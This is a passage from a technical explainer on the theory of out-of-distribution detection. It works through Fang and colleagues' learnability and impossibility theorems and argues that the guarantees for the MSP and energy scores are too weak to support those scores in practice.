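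But overlap doesn't always break the linear condition. Suppose an ID input at x is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and the loss for rejecting an ID input is half the loss for giving it the wrong class. Guessing either class is wrong half the time, so its expected loss equals the loss for rejecting. Rejecting x is therefore an optimal choice for both ID and OOD inputs, whatever π is. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because the lowest ID error is no longer 0. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection with several ID classes is learnable in some special cases with overlap.

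The four impossibility theorems are Theorems 4 to 7 in the preprint. They are Theorems 5, 6, 8 and 9 in the version that Fang and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, because that version numbers lemmas and theorems in one sequence.

### If they may not overlap

The separate space contains only domains whose ID and OOD supports don't overlap. (The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its inputs can occur.) No input is ambiguous, so for each domain some classifier makes no ID-versus-OOD mistakes, but H may not contain it.

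According to Theorem 5, detection isn't learnable in the separate space if H meets three conditions:

- For every point, some classifier in H labels it "OOD".
- H has a finite VC dimension when one considers only whether its classifiers accept or reject.
- There is no finite limit on how many points a classifier in H can accept.

The interval classifiers from the PAC example meet all three. Suppose P_ID is uniform on the points 1 and 3, and every OOD input is at 2. An interval that covers all three points makes no ID errors but misses every OOD input, so its mixed error is π. An interval that covers only 1 rejects every OOD input but also half of the ID inputs, so its mixed error is (1 − π)/2. The first interval has the lower error when π is below one third, and the second does when π is above one third. This is the same kind of choice as with the ambiguous point, although no input here is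 ambiguous. By a similar calculation, the algorithm's worst-case average excess error is at least one third, however much data it has.

The general proof constructs such a domain for any H that meets the conditions:

1. Let v be the VC dimension. By the third condition, one can choose v + 2 points that some classifier in H accepts all at once.
2. There are 2^(v+2) ways to accept or reject these points. By a counting result called the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, classifiers with VC dimension v can produce at most 2^(v+2) − v − 3 of them. At least one missing pattern therefore accepts some points and rejects others.
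3. Let P_ID be uniform on the points that this pattern accepts and P_OOD uniform on those it rejects. The supports don't overlap, so the domain belongs to the separate space. No classifier in H gets every point right, so the lowest mixed error at π = 0.5 is above 0.
4. The lowest ID error is 0, because one classifier accepts all the points. If detection were learnable, the linear condition would hold, so the lowest OOD error would have to be above 0. In other words, no classifier in H could reject all the OOD points.
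5. By the first condition, however, H has a classifier that rejects any one of these points. The separate space also contains domains in which all OOD inputs fall on a single one of them. A successful algorithm must learn to reject that point. Since the ID data are the same in all these domains, it must learn to reject every OOD point together, which contradicts step 4.

For intervals, v is 2. Four points have 16 patterns, and intervals produce only 11 of them.

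The last step depends on not knowing P_OOD, which is a different kind of ignorance from the examples so far. Suppose each classifier in H rejects exactly one number and accepts all others. This H has a VC dimension of 1. Let every ID input be at 1, and let the OOD inputs be either all at 2 or all at 3. In both cases, H contains a perfect classifier. But the training data are all ones, so the algorithm has to guess which number to reject. In at least one of the two cases, it guesses wrong at least half the time. Knowing π wouldn't help, because π doesn't determine whether the OOD inputs are at 2 or 3.

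### Why a finite VC dimension is an obstacle

In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension limits which patterns the classifiers can fit, so a classifier that does well in training is unlikely to have done so by chance. The limit may also rule out the perfect classifier, but learning is still possible because the algorithm can measure each classifier's errors on both kinds of example and choose the best compromise.

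An OOD detector that trains only on ID data can observe only its ID errors. If H lacks the perfect classifier for a domain, reducing those errors may increase OOD errors, and the detector can't find the best compromise between the two. Under the first and third conditions, a finite VC dimension guarantees that H lacks the perfect classifier for some domain in the separate space.

Limiting the number of possible inputs doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Although Theorem 5 assumes there is no finite limit on how many points a classifier can accept, the proof requires only one classifier that accepts v + 2 points. Interval classifiers on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 fail for the same reason as intervals on the number line.

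Enlarging H until it contains every possible classifier removes this obstacle but creates another. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, P_ID is uniform on half of them and P_OOD is uniform on the other half. From 1,000 training examples, the algorithm can identify at most 1,000 of the ID inputs. If it doesn't know how the inputs are divided, it cannot tell the remaining ID inputs, of which there are at least 499,000, from the 500,000 OOD inputs. Averaged over all possible divisions, its error at π = 0.5 is at least 49.9%, even though H contains a perfect classifier for each one. More training data would help here, but for any fixed amount of data, the same problem arises when the set of possible inputs is large enough. No single rate ε(n) can therefore work if the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

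This is why ordinary PAC learning needs a finite VC dimension. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves a version of this "no free lunch" result for OOD detection. It defines the VC dimension of the domain space as the size of the largest set of points that the domains can divide between ID and OOD in every possible way. If this dimension is infinite and the domain space doesn't restrict how the distributions spread their probability within their supports, detection isn't learnable, even with every classifier available.

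The reverse doesn't hold, because the paper also constructs a domain space with a VC dimension of only 1 in which detection isn't learnable. It uses this construction to prove that the separate space on real-valued inputs isn't learnable, even when H contains all classifiers and the amount of data needed is allowed to vary between domains. Choosing a better hypothesis space is therefore not enough to make the whole separate space learnable, and one also has to restrict the distributions.

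### Ranking instead of deciding

In the example with points 1, 2 and 3, detection is easier to learn when AUC is the measure of success, because AUC depends on neither a threshold nor π. Ranking 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 gives an AUC of 0.875, the best possible for this pairing, for every π.

For AUC, the algorithm picks a score from a set of scores, ℛ, instead of picking a classifier from H. Detection is learnable if, for every domain in the space,

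E_S [ sup_r AUC(r) − AUC(A(S)) ] ≤ ε(n)

where sup_r AUC(r) is the highest AUC that scores in ℛ reach or approach. As before, ε(n) must fall to 0 and be the same for all domains.

Now only P_OOD is unknown. Consider two domains with the same P_ID but different OOD distributions, P_1 and P_2, and suppose that the domain space also contains their mixtures with that P_ID. For a fixed score, the AUC on a mixture of P_1 and P_2 is the weighted average of its AUCs on the two. The straight-line argument from before then gives Theorem 3. If detection is learnable, then for every weight w,

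best AUC on w P_1 + (1 − w) P_2 = w (best AUC on P_1) + (1 − w) (best AUC on P_2)

In effect, one score has to be nearly the best for both OOD distributions.

Theorem 6 gives the impossibility result for the total space. It requires only that ℛ contain one score that ranks some point x above another point x′, and one that ranks x′ above x. Let P_ID be uniform on x and x′, and let the OOD inputs be either all at x or all at x′. If they are all at x, the best score ranks x below x′. The OOD inputs then score below the ID inputs at x′ and tie with those at x, so the AUC is 0.75. The same score has an AUC of 0.25 if the OOD inputs are all at x′. Giving both points the same score yields 0.5 in either case. Whatever score the algorithm chooses, its average AUC over the two cases is 0.5, which is 0.25 below the best possible, and more ID data can't reduce this gap.

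For the separate space, Theorem 7 assumes that ℛ contains, for every point, a score that ranks that point below all others. It also assumes that the comparisons "does x score higher than x′?" have a finite VC dimension d, and that there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs. With the natural logarithm, this minimum is about 1,470 inputs for d = 10.

The proof works by counting rankings. There are 2^m − 2 ways to divide m points into a non-empty ID group and a non-empty OOD group. A single ranking without ties perfectly separates only m − 1 of these divisions, one for each place where it can be cut. With four points, it separates 3 of the 14 divisions. Because d is finite, the number of rankings that ℛ can produce grows only like a power of m, while the number of divisions grows exponentially. With enough points, there is therefore a division that no score in ℛ separates perfectly,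 so the best AUC for it is below 1. But if all the OOD inputs were at any one of that division's OOD points, the best AUC would be 1, because some score in ℛ ranks that point lowest. The condition in Theorem 3 therefore fails.

### Success against every OOD distribution

The definition requires one algorithm to succeed against every OOD distribution in the domain space. Ordinary PAC learning also requires success on every distribution, but there the algorithm trains on examples from the distribution it will be tested on. In OOD detection, the same ID data can be paired with many different OOD distributions, and the algorithm gets no examples to distinguish them, so a few domains that require conflicting decisions are enough to prove that detection isn't learnable.

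Practical users may need much less. Someone who deploys a food classifier wants it to reject selfies and other non-food photographs that people are likely to upload. They may not care that a mathematician could choose OOD inputs to match the exact patterns the classifier's hypothesis space can't represent.

Detection can also be unlearnable even when a nearly perfect detector exists. Suppose 2% of ID inputs and 2% of OOD inputs come from the same distribution, and H contains classifiers that sort all other inputs correctly. The algorithm has to choose whether to accept or reject the shared inputs without knowing π. Its worst-case average excess error is at least 1%, so detection isn't learnable for this pairing when π is unknown. But these classifiers are never more than two percentage points worse than the best one, which most users would probably find acceptable. Theorems 4 to 7 rule out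 an excess error that shrinks to zero at one rate across the whole domain space, but they don't imply that the error is large on any particular kind of OOD data.

Fang and colleagues conclude that a single algorithm shouldn't be expected to work in all scenarios, and that different scenarios need different algorithms. This follows from the theorems if "all scenarios" means all domains in the total space, or in a separate space where the conditions hold. The theorems don't rule out an algorithm that works on most of the data people encounter. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* suggests that existing detectors may do reasonably well in tests because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties and the samples are closer to an average case than to the worst one.

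## Do the three scores come with a learnability guarantee?

The three scores have only a narrow learnability guarantee, which doesn't cover how people use them. Fang and colleagues prove that detectors built on MSP, the temperature-scaled softmax score or the energy score can make OOD detection learnable if ID and OOD inputs never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. They present this as theoretical support for the three methods. But the proof relies on so few properties of the scores that it also works for the energy score with the wrong sign, and the learner it uses simply memorises the training inputs.

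### The score-based hypothesis space

Fang and colleagues start from fully connected ReLU networks, in which each unit receives all the previous layer's outputs. An architecture is a list of layer sizes, from the number of input values to the number of logits, l.

To define the hypothesis space, they fix an architecture, a score S, its temperature and a threshold λ. Every choice of weights and biases then gives one detector, which accepts x if

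S(f(x)) ≥ λ

and labels it "OOD" otherwise. The score-based hypothesis space is the set of all these detectors. For the two softmax scores, λ must lie strictly between 1/l and 1, because a λ of 1/l or less would accept everything and a λ of 1 or more would reject everything. For the energy score, Fang and colleagues assume that λ is positive, although their argument works for any λ.

Here λ is fixed before the learner looks for weights to suit it, whereas people normally train a network and then choose λ based on its scores.

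The detector doesn't predict a class, so Fang and colleagues add a second classifier to predict one for each accepted input. They choose the two independently, so one network may predict the classes while another supplies the logits for the score. In practice, the same logits are usually used for both.

The temperature-scaled score in the theorems also leaves out ODIN's change to the input.

### What the theorems state

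Theorem 14 assumes that giving an ID input the wrong class incurs no more loss than rejecting it, which is true if all mistakes count equally. Under this assumption, for each of the three scores, some architecture makes detection learnable in the separate space if and only if the set of possible inputs, X, is finite. Once an architecture is large enough, detection stays learnable if it is enlarged further. The theorem also covers networks that have an extra output for "OOD" instead of a score.

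For every finite input set X, some large enough network works, but no single architecture works for all of them. If X is infinite, no architecture works.

Theorem 15 gives the same result for AUC, which uses no threshold. It requires that for every input x, some network in the space gives x a lower score than all other inputs. Fang and colleagues show how to build one. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute difference between a value in x and the corresponding value in another input x′, because |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a). The sum of these differences over all values is zero when x′ = x and positive otherwise. If every logit equals this sum, the energy score is lowest at x. For the softmax scores, the first logit equals the sum and the others equal its negative, so all logits are equal at x and the score is at its minimum of 1/l. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values,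 one hidden layer of 6,144 units is enough.

If ID and OOD inputs may overlap, the results are negative. By Theorem 18, detection with a single ID class isn't learnable with any of the three scores if the domain space includes even one overlapping pairing at every OOD share π below 1. The proof sets the last layer's weights to zero, so the logits equal the biases for every input. Some biases make the detector accept every input, which gives zero ID error, and others make it reject every input, which gives zero OOD error. The lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error are therefore both zero, and under that condition overlap rules out learnability.

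Even with a single ID class, the network needs at least two outputs for the theorem to apply to softmax scores, because the softmax of one logit is always 1. An ordinary classifier has one output per class, so it would have only one here.

Theorem 19 is the corresponding result for AUC. It applies the two-point example behind Theorem 6 to the three scores. The OOD inputs are either all at x or all at x′, and both points also occur among the ID inputs. Detection isn't learnable in a space that contains the domains for both cases.

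The unavoidable loss can be small. If x and x′ each make up 1% of ID inputs, the best possible AUC is 99.5% in either domain. An algorithm that gives both points the same score, below all others, gets 99.0% in both. No algorithm can do better on average over the two domains, so detection isn't learnable, but few users would care about a loss of half a percentage point.

According to Fang and colleagues, Theorems 14 and 15 show that the three scores "can guarantee the learnability of OOD detection". They say this supports the papers that introduced MSP, ODIN and energy. They had already made the claim for error rates in 2022, in a paper where Theorem 14 appears as Theorem 10. Yixuan Li is an author of both theory papers and of the ODIN and energy papers. Whether the claim is right depends on what the proof requires of a score.

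### How the proof works

When there are infinitely many inputs, Theorem 5, the earlier impossibility result for the separate space, shows that detection isn't learnable. Its conditions hold because ReLU networks of a fixed architecture have a finite VC dimension, and so do the detectors obtained by thresholding any of the three scores computed from their logits. The hypothesis space also contains a detector that rejects everything and one that accepts everything, and therefore accepts infinitely many inputs.

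For finitely many inputs, the main step is Lemma 21. It states that a large enough network can produce every possible division of the inputs into accepted and rejected ones:

1. Choose one logit vector that scores above λ and one that scores below it. Each needs some room around it, so that small changes to the logits don't carry the score across λ.
2. Take any division of the inputs. Assign the high-scoring vector to every input that should be accepted and the low-scoring vector to every input that should be rejected.
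3. Because there are only finitely many inputs, some continuous function passes through all the assigned values. By a standard approximation theorem, a large enough ReLU network comes as close to this function as one likes on all the inputs. Its scores are then all on the correct side of λ.
4. There are finitely many divisions, so one can choose an architecture large enough for all of them.

For example, with the energy score at T = 1 and λ = 6, the earlier input A, with logits (8, 2, 2), has a score of 8.005 and is accepted. Input D, with logits (5, 4, −9), has a score of 5.313 and is rejected. A network that outputs roughly A's logits for some images and roughly D's for all the others therefore accepts only the first group. Errors of up to 0.5 in each logit don't affect these decisions, because they change the energy score by at most 0.5. The accepted images could be all photographs of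 cats, or all images whose top-left pixel has an even value.

Theorem 9 completes the proof by showing that detection is learnable in the separate space if there are finitely many inputs and the detectors can divide them in every possible way.

### Scores that pass the same test

Lemma 21 uses only one property of a score. In mathematical terms, the set of logit vectors that score at least λ and the set that score below λ must each contain a non-empty open set, which is the "room" in the first step. MSP, the temperature-scaled score and the energy score have this property because they are continuous and take values on both sides of λ. A great many other functions have it too:

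| Score | λ | Logits for accepted inputs | Logits for rejected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9 | A: 0.995 | D: 0.731 |
| Softmax score at T = 1000 | 0.3348 | B: 0.33511 | A: 0.33467 |
| Energy score at T = 1 | 6 | A: 8.005 | D: 5.313 |
| Energy score with its sign reversed | −6 | D: −5.313 | A: −8.005 |
| First logit alone | 6 | A: 8 | D: 5 |

(B is the earlier input with logits (4, −4, −4).)

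If the sign of the energy score is reversed, swapping the network's two logit vectors is enough. The first logit also works as a score, although on a trained classifier it measures only the evidence for one class. Even the rule "accept if the first class has the largest logit" works. The infinite case also holds for these alternatives, because their detectors have a finite VC dimension and include one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. Theorem 14 therefore holds for all of them, in both directions.

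The energy score had an average AUROC of 91.88% in the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, and reversing its sign on the same network would give 8.12%. The theorem applies equally to both versions, so it isn't a reason to use the energy score. It also can't be used to rank energy against MSP or one temperature against another. The theorem covers every λ in the allowed range, too. With ten classes and a λ of 0.11, MSP would accept practically every input to a normal trained classifier, but the theorem still applies because the learner can pick other weights.

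The proof would still be weak if it didn't let a separate classifier name the classes. In the example, the detecting network gives its largest logit to the first class for every accepted input, so it would be useless as a classifier. But the logits (8, 2, 2), (2, 8, 2) and (2, 2, 8) all have the same energy score, so one network can do both jobs by outputting whichever has its largest logit in the correct class. The same change works for the reversed energy score, using permutations of D's logits, so it doesn't make the theorem any more favourable to the original version.

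The finite half of the theorem could probably be extended to the full ODIN method, but the extension would be similarly unhelpful. A large enough network can be constant in a small area around each of finitely many inputs. The gradient at those inputs is then zero, so ODIN's input change does nothing and the method reduces to the temperature-scaled score.

### Any weights or trained weights

The hypothesis space contains every setting of the weights, but Liu and colleagues compute their basic energy score from a network already trained to classify. Theorem 14 guarantees that some algorithm can find good weights from ID data, but it doesn't guarantee that cross-entropy training will find them.

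The network size that Lemma 21 requires makes it harder to draw conclusions about trained networks. A network that can produce any division of the inputs can also fit all its training examples and still give an OOD input almost any logits. In the separate space, that input never appears in the training data, so the cross-entropy loss has no term for it, and more ID data wouldn't determine its logits. Two networks with the same training loss could give it logits of (8, 2, 2) and (5, 4, −9), so the same threshold could accept it for one network and reject it for the other.

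Thresholding the MSP of a classifier trained in this way isn't the algorithm that the theorem guarantees, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are two classes and every ID input is the same ambiguous image, a handwritten digit that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. The loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The best-fitting network's MSP on this image therefore approaches 0.5 as the amount of training data grows.

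The threshold must be above 0.5, so the detector eventually rejects the image. Rejecting it is always an error, whereas accepting it and guessing a class would be wrong only half the time. When there are no OOD inputs, the excess error is 0.5, and it doesn't shrink as the training set grows. Lowering λ to 0.5 doesn't help, because the detector would then accept every input. The same argument applies at any other temperature, since two equal logits always give a softmax score of 0.5.

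The energy score avoids this exact problem because both logits could be high. But adding the same constant to both changes the energy score without changing the loss, so a network with low training loss could either accept or reject the image. Real training procedures favour some of these solutions over others, which may be why the scores often work in tests, but Theorem 14 doesn't depend on the training procedure.

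The 2022 paper includes a small experiment with the energy detector. Fang and colleagues trained it on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 examples, with and without overlap between the ID and OOD data, and plotted its error and the lowest achievable error against the OOD share π. With overlap, the lowest achievable error followed a bent line, which the detector's straight lines couldn't match. Without overlap, it followed a straight line, and they conclude that the detector may be able to approximate it. The experiment illustrates the linear condition well but provides little evidence about the energy score, because any detector's expected error is a straight line in π if the detector doesn't know π, and learnability requires success on every domain in the space.

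### A learner that memorises

Fang and colleagues' proof for a single ID class uses an algorithm that does succeed when the number of possible inputs is finite. It accepts an input only if its distance to some training example is less than half the smallest distance between any two different possible inputs. Only an exact copy of a training example is that close, so the algorithm flags every input it hasn't seen in training.

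In the separate space, an OOD input can never be a copy of an ID training example, so the learner's OOD error is zero. Its ID error is the chance that a new ID input didn't occur in the training set. Another of their lemmas bounds this chance:

1. An input with probability p is missing from n independent training examples with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−np).
2. Its expected contribution to the ID error is therefore at most p exp(−np). This is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718.
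3. Adding up the contributions of all |X| possible inputs gives

expected ID error ≤ |X| / (en)

For a fixed finite X, this goes to zero as n grows, at a rate that is the same for every domain, as the definition of learnability requires. (The proof in the paper goes on to use distances between inputs and gets a weaker bound.)

The learner can be quite good if there are few possible inputs. A form with ten yes-or-no questions can be filled out in 1,024 ways, so with 50,000 training examples the bound is 0.75%.

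This learner fits into the score-based hypothesis space if we pick weights that give A's logits to every input in the training set and D's logits to every other input. The result is formally an energy detector with λ = 6, but it works as a lookup table. The energy score contributes nothing to its success. The learner doesn't use similarity between inputs, so it flags a training photograph as OOD if one pixel changes slightly.

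### How many images are there?

Any digital image format with a fixed size allows only finitely many images, so Theorem 14 seems to cover image classification. But "finite" can still mean far too many. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images is

256^3072 ≈ 10^7398

For CIFAR-10's n = 50,000 training images, the bound on the memorising learner's ID error is about 10^7393. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound places no real limit on it. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 10^7399 training images. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, there are more than 10^362,507 possible images.

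The learner would also do badly in practice. New photographs almost never match old ones in every pixel, so it would flag nearly all ID inputs as OOD.

A better algorithm couldn't make the guarantee useful for the whole separate space. The argument from the earlier example, with a million possible inputs, half of them ID, applies even more strongly here because the 50,000 training images cover practically none of the possible ones. Averaged over all ways of dividing the images into ID and OOD, any algorithm's error at π = 0.5 is practically 50%, which is no better than flagging everything. The excess error that the theorem allows at n = 50,000 therefore can't be much below 50% for any algorithm.

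Real ID images aren't a random half of all possible pixel patterns. Photographs of birds, for example, have a lot in common, and useful detectors exploit this. But this is an assumption about the data that the separate space doesn't include.

The network would also have to be impossibly large. For a single ID class and finitely many inputs, Fang and colleagues prove in Theorem 8 that detection is learnable in the separate space only if the detectors can produce every division of the inputs, except possibly the one that rejects them all. There are 2^|X| divisions, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. A network that stores W weights and biases as 32-bit numbers can produce at most 2^(32W) of them, so W must be at least about |X|/32. For 32 × 32 colour images, W would have to be more than 10^7396. This count doesn't apply to weights with unlimited precision, which the theorem allows,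 but the VC dimension of a realistic network is also far too small.

The same theory therefore implies that detection of 32 × 32 images in the separate space is not learnable for any network that fits on a computer. Fang and colleagues conclude from Theorem 14 that a larger network is more likely to make detection learnable. A larger network is more likely to meet the theorem's condition, but no network that anyone could build would come close for images.

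The AUC version has the same difficulty. By Theorem 7, detection is learnable under AUC only if the number of possible inputs is within a limit set by d, the VC dimension of the comparisons between inputs. Even if d were a trillion, 10^15 or more possible inputs would be too many.

### Training first and choosing λ afterwards

A hypothesis space closer to normal practice would contain a single trained network and every possible threshold λ, so the learner would only have to choose λ. This space fails the linear condition for nearly any real score.

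A low enough threshold λ accepts everything and a high enough λ rejects everything, so the lowest possible ID and OOD errors are each zero. With π unknown, detection is learnable for a given pair of distributions only if λ can be chosen to make both errors arbitrarily small at once. This requires the ID scores to lie almost entirely above the OOD scores. Neither energy nor MSP came close to this separation in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. If those test images are representative, detection by choosing λ isn't learnable on such data.

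This standard is so strict that even a score with an AUROC of 99.9% would fail it, because a tiny overlap between ID and OOD scores violates the linear condition. The negative result is therefore no better than Theorem 14 at distinguishing good scores from bad ones. Both results concern whether the excess error eventually reaches zero, but a user needs to know how large the errors are with their own network and data.

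### What would count as a guarantee for these scores?

A guarantee for the scores as people use them would have to start from the network that a specified training procedure produces from n ID examples. It would compute S from that network's logits and set λ on held-out ID data. For every OOD distribution in a clearly described set, it would then have to show that, with high probability over the training and held-out data,

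share of ID inputs with S(x) < λ is at most α

share of OOD inputs with S(x) ≥ λ is at most β

The bounds α and β would have to be small enough to be useful for networks and training sets of realistic size.

The conformal rule for setting λ already provides much of the ID part of the guarantee, but the OOD part is missing. The OOD part would require showing that training gives the described OOD inputs low scores. Theorem 14 doesn't show this, because its learner can choose the weights without regard to how classifiers are trained.

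For MSP, the argument would have to bound the network's confidence on OOD inputs. That bound couldn't cover all inputs far from the training data, because Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray. For the energy score, the argument would also have to control the common level of the logits, using something other than the cross-entropy loss, such as weight decay or the extra loss in energy fine-tuning.

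One can also test whether such a proof is about the score by reversing the score's sign. If the proof still works, it can't explain why the original score detects OOD inputs.

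## Under which assumptions can a detector be guaranteed to work?

Strong enough assumptions about the inputs can guarantee that a detector works, even if it trains only on ID data. One such assumption is that every OOD input lies more than a known distance from every ID input. Most of the learners behind these guarantees accept inputs close to the training examples and reject the rest. None of them trains a classifier in the usual way and then thresholds its softmax or energy score. An ordinary threshold on MSP or energy can have a guarantee on how many OOD inputs it misses, but only if the user also has unlabelled inputs from deployment and knows roughly how many of them are OOD.

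### A short list of possible ID distributions

Fang and colleagues consider the case where the ID data come from one of finitely many distributions, although the number of OOD distributions may be infinite. They prove (Theorem 11) that detection on a bounded input space is then learnable if and only if the hypothesis space H meets a "compatibility condition". For each ID distribution and any tolerance, H must contain one classifier whose ID and OOD errors are both within that tolerance of the lowest in H, whichever possible OOD distribution occurs.

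For each possible ID distribution, the learner in the proof stores a sample and a classifier that meets the condition. It then finds the stored sample closest to the training data, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, and returns the classifier stored with it. If the possible distributions were CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, the learner would only have to identify which of the three its data came from.

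This assumes the hard part is already done. With one ID class, H usually contains a detector that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, so the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error are both zero. H must then also contain a nearly perfect detector for every possible OOD distribution, and someone must have found it before training begins. The stored detectors could be thresholded energy scores, but the learner doesn't train them.

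Fang and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because researchers have only finitely many ID datasets. But someone who builds a classifier for apple leaves probably has data from a distribution that none of those datasets represent.

### Inputs that fill the whole space

Theorem 12 allows infinitely many ID distributions but restricts how the inputs are spread out. It fixes a reference distribution μ, such as the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and requires an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs to have a density relative to μ between 1/b and b everywhere that μ covers. The combined inputs therefore can't be too sparse or too concentrated in any part of that space. The theorem also assumes realizability and a finite Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels.

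The learner uses a set of reference points from μ. Among the classifiers that make no mistakes on the ID training data, it picks the one that labels the most reference points "OOD". For example, suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0.2, 0.6], OOD inputs are uniform on the rest of [0, 1], and each classifier accepts one interval. If the training examples range from 0.21 to 0.59, the learner picks an interval that extends only slightly beyond them, because a much wider one would reject fewer reference points.

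The proof takes four steps:

1. The classifier fits the ID data and H has a finite dimension, so with enough data its ID error e is small.
2. Where ID inputs occur, their density is at least 2/b. The part of the ID region that the classifier wrongly rejects therefore has a probability of at most be/2 under μ.
3. The perfect classifier also fits the training data, and it rejects the whole OOD region. The learner's choice rejects at least as much of the space, apart from sampling error in the reference points. Since little of what it rejects is in the ID region, it misses at most about be/2 of the OOD region.
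4. The density of OOD inputs is at most 2b, so the OOD error is at most about b²e.

In the interval example, b can be 1.25, so the OOD error is at most about 1.6 times the ID error. With b = 100, the bound is 10,000 times the ID error.

The reference points act as artificial outliers, like the extra images in outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning. Those methods use collected images, which may leave large parts of the input space uncovered, whereas the theorem requires reference points from everywhere μ covers. If μ is uniform over pixel values, practically all the reference points are random noise, and training a network to reject noise doesn't teach it to reject photographs of unfamiliar objects.

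Theorem 13 gives a similar result for AUC. Its learner chooses a score and a cut-off together so that all ID training inputs score above the cut-off and as few reference points as possible do.

Theorem 16 applies the density bounds to detectors that threshold MSP, the temperature-scaled score or the energy score of a ReLU network. It assumes that there is one ID class and that H contains a best classifier for every domain. Under these assumptions, learnability, the linear condition, the compatibility condition and realizability are equivalent. The lowest ID and OOD errors are again both zero, so by the linear condition the lowest mixed error is zero too. H therefore contains a perfect classifier. For AUC, Theorem 17 shows only that realizability implies learnability and that learnability implies the linear condition for AUC.

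Fang and colleagues count both theorems as further support for the three scores. But the proof of Theorem 16 uses only the detectors' finite VC dimension and their ability to accept or reject everything, so the theorem, like the finite-input theorem, also holds for the energy score with the wrong sign. Its learner searches all possible weights for a detector that rejects the most reference points, rather than thresholding a trained classifier.

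### Accepting only what cannot be OOD

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for a given accuracy and confidence, one sample size is enough for every domain. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner can reach that accuracy and confidence by drawing examples until it decides to stop, even if the number it needs differs between domains. They mostly consider one ID class and let H contain every classifier.

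Their basic rule accepts an input only if no domain that fits the training data could produce it as an OOD input. The rule never misses an OOD input, so its only possible errors are rejected ID inputs. If we assume only that ID and OOD supports don't overlap, any input outside the training set could be OOD, so the rule accepts only exact copies of training examples, like the memorising learner behind the finite-input theorem.

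No other rule does well under that assumption alone. Suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1], except possibly for a tiny gap, and that if there is a gap, all OOD inputs are at one point inside it. If the gap is small enough, the learner can't detect it from the training data. If the learner accepts a typical point with probability q, its error is πq when the OOD inputs are at that point, and about (1 − π)(1 − q) when there is no gap. The best compromise is q = 1 − π, which makes both errors π(1 − π), or 25% when half of the inputs are OOD. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can get its expected error below π(1 − π) on every domain, even if it is given π and can draw any number of examples.

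They also disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues. As they quote it, detection is learnable if H is learnable in the ordinary sense and contains, for each domain, a classifier close to both the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error. In one of their counterexamples, each classifier rejects exactly one whole number, so the VC dimension is 1. The ID inputs are spread almost evenly over the numbers from 1 to n, except for one number m, and every OOD input is m. H contains a perfect classifier for each domain, but if n is a million, a learner with 100 training examples can't tell which of the numbers it hasn't seen is m. For any larger sample, some larger n causes the same problem.

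This example even meets the compatibility condition, because each ID distribution occurs with only one OOD distribution. But it has infinitely many ID distributions, so Theorem 11 doesn't apply. The theorem's restriction to finitely many ID distributions is therefore essential.

### A known gap between ID and OOD inputs

Now assume that every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every ID input. If the learner accepts an input only when it lies within τ of some training example, it never accepts an OOD input.

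In one dimension, we can also calculate the ID error. Suppose the ID inputs lie in an interval of length R = 10 and τ = 0.5.

1. Divide the interval into M = R/τ = 20 cells of length 0.5. If a cell contains a training example, the learner accepts the whole cell.
2. Ignore every cell with a probability below ε/M. Together, these cells add less than ε to the ID error.
3. N training examples all miss a given one of the other cells with probability at most (1 − ε/M)^N, which is at most exp(−εN/M).
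4. The probability that they miss at least one of these cells is at most M exp(−εN/M). This is at most δ if N is at least (M/ε) log(M/δ).

This gives about 2,400 examples for an ID error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The learner works much like the memorising learner, but with cells in place of single inputs, so the earlier bound on the average ID error becomes M/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718. 148 examples are then enough to bring the average below 5%.

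The sample size depends on R, so detection is uniformly learnable only if R has a known limit. Without one, detection is still non-uniformly learnable, because the learner can first draw enough examples to find a range that contains most ID inputs.

Fang and colleagues make a similar remark about a practical detector that uses the distance from an input to its nearest training examples in feature space. They state that this detector is consistent, meaning its excess error goes to zero as the training set grows, when there is a fixed gap, the input space is compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary numerical inputs) and the ID classes are themselves learnable. This is the closest match between a guarantee and a detector in common use, but it applies to a detector that thresholds a distance instead of a softmax or energy score.

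### Smooth densities and convex regions

A detector can be guaranteed to work without a fixed gap if the supports don't overlap and the OOD density is Hölder continuous. This means the density differs by at most C·r^γ between two points at distance r, for known constants C and γ. The OOD density is zero at every ID input, so it must be low nearby. A learner can therefore accept every small cell that contains a training example.

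With smaller cells, the detector accepts fewer OOD inputs but needs more training data. If C = γ = 1 and ID inputs lie on an interval of length 10, cells of length 0.001 limit the OOD error to 1%. This takes 10,000 cells, and about 74,000 training examples are then needed for the bound M/(eN) to guarantee an average ID error below 5%.

If the ID density is Hölder continuous instead, the learner accepts only cells with enough training examples. This amounts to thresholding an estimate of the ID density, which is how Liu and colleagues hoped the energy score would work. However, ordinary training doesn't make the energy score follow the density, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the energy score.

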